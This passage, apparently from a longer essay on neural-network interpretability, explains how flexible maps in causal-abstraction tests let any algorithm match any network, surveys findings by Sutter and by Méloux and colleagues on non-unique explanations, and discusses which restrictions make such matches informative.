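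Sutter and colleagues use a task with four items. The answer is "true" if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The proposed algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. For A, A, B, C, the results are "match" and "no match", so the answer is "false". For D, E, F, F, the results are "no match" and "match", so the answer is also "false". If we copy the first pair's result from the second run into the first run, both results are then "no match", and the answer should change to "true".

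To try this on a network, researchers need to know which part of its state holds the decision about the first pair. They find it with a map that translates the state into variables, so that they can swap one variable and translate the result back. The simplest map uses the network's units as they are. A linear map rotates the axes first, so that a variable can be spread over many units. A non-linear map can bend and rearrange the states in complicated ways. In each case, researchers adjust the map to make the swaps work, then score it by how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction on new swaps.

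A small example shows what goes wrong if the map can be anything. Suppose a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and correctly outputs 1 when they differ. Each pair of inputs puts it in a different internal state, which we can write as a single number:

| Inputs | State | Output | Are both on? | Is at least one on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2.1 | 0 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | no | yes |
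| 1, 0 | 3.7 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1.6 | 0 | yes | yes |

One person claims that the network stores the two inputs separately and compares them at the end. Their map translates 2.1 as "0, 0", 0.4 as "0, 1" and so on. If we copy the first input from the run with 1, 1 into the run with 0, 0, the map gives "1, 0", which translates back to 3.7, and the network outputs 1 as predicted. Every swap leads to a row of the table, and the network already gives the right answer for every row, so this account can't fail.

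Another person claims that the network works out the last two columns and outputs 1 if at least one input is on but not both. Copying the value of "both are on" from the last run into the first gives "both are on, but not at least one", which no input produces. The algorithm outputs 0 for this combination, so the map can assign it any unused state for which the network also outputs 0. Every other combination that a swap can produce is already in the table. This account can't fail either, although nobody has looked at how the network arrived at 2.1 or 3.7. Any four different numbers would have worked, just as any four objects would in Newman's argument.

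Sutter and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under certain conditions:

- the possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless;
- different inputs always produce different states in every layer;
- some state in each layer produces each possible output;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.

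They argue that these conditions are realistic, though some networks don't meet them. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data.

In practice, researchers can find maps good enough to mislead them. Sutter and colleagues gave small language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They compared the models with a proposed algorithm that has one intermediate step, which records the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched the models perfectly even when their weights were still random and they couldn't do the task.

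The choice of map also changed what the researchers would have concluded about a trained network. On the task with two pairs, linear maps made the decisions about the pairs look much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With non-linear maps, that difference vanished. However, even the flexible maps failed to match a third algorithm, which copies the first item and scored only about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network contained the information but the map was too small to extract it.

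### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a strict map leaves only one explanation, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. The first example has two hidden layers of three units each. Like the network in the table above, it outputs 1 when its two inputs differ.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that do the whole task when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit as a series of simple logical steps, such as "both are on", and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit that agreed with the units' activity.

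Next they worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and searching the network for places where swapping states would have the predicted effects. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. These matches did not use a flexible map, because each step had to correspond to particular units.

The median number of interpreted circuits grew with the size of the network, from 38 with hidden layers of two units to 910,000 with hidden layers of five. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and choosing the smallest didn't single out one explanation either. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network then had fewer units to spare for each.

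Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, but these may be compatible, because a network might do the same step twice. If a building has two staircases, closing either one shows that the other is enough to get people upstairs, but not which one people normally use, and they may use both. The different algorithms for the same circuit are harder to reconcile.

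All these networks are tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might disappear in much larger systems, but argue that someone would have to show why.

### Which restrictions make a match informative

A match is informative if the map could have failed to produce it. The most direct way to ensure this is to decide which kinds of map to allow, such as only linear ones, before looking at the results. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues studied, the score with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. We would expect this if the map were detecting something the model had learned.

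This restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they don't always. A linear map will miss whatever a network stores in another way. It can also perform part of the task itself, since linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, because a match found with an unrestricted map proves nothing, while any restriction assumes something about how the network stores information, which is what researchers want to find out.

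Testing the map on unfamiliar cases requires a weaker assumption. Sutter and colleagues fitted a non-linear map using one set of names, and it did badly on sentences with different names. A map that works like a lookup table has no entries for new names, whereas one that captures how the model tracks names should still work. The new cases have to differ in the right respect, though, because the same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names.

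Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the map fits equally well, the original match isn't evidence of anything the trained network has learned, and the original test was not severe in Mayo's sense.

Restricting the map doesn't solve the problem Méloux and colleagues found. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, so that anyone who leaves out a part has to show that the part makes no difference. That would rule out a circuit that works alone but has little influence when the rest of the network is running.

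They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Engineers who want to correct a network's mistakes may be content with any account that correctly predicts what their changes will do. Other researchers object that swapping states can activate "dormant pathways", which play no part in the network's normal operation, much as treating every patient in the imagined ward triggered a rule that had never applied before. An account based on such a pathway could help engineers control the network and still be wrong about how it usually works.

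The comparison of the two skulls avoids much of this difficulty because Kumar and colleagues didn't fit a map, so nobody could adjust one until the trained network passed. A weight is a definite part of the network, and anyone can change it and look at the resulting picture. They did have to rely on people's judgement of whether the altered picture was still a coherent skull.
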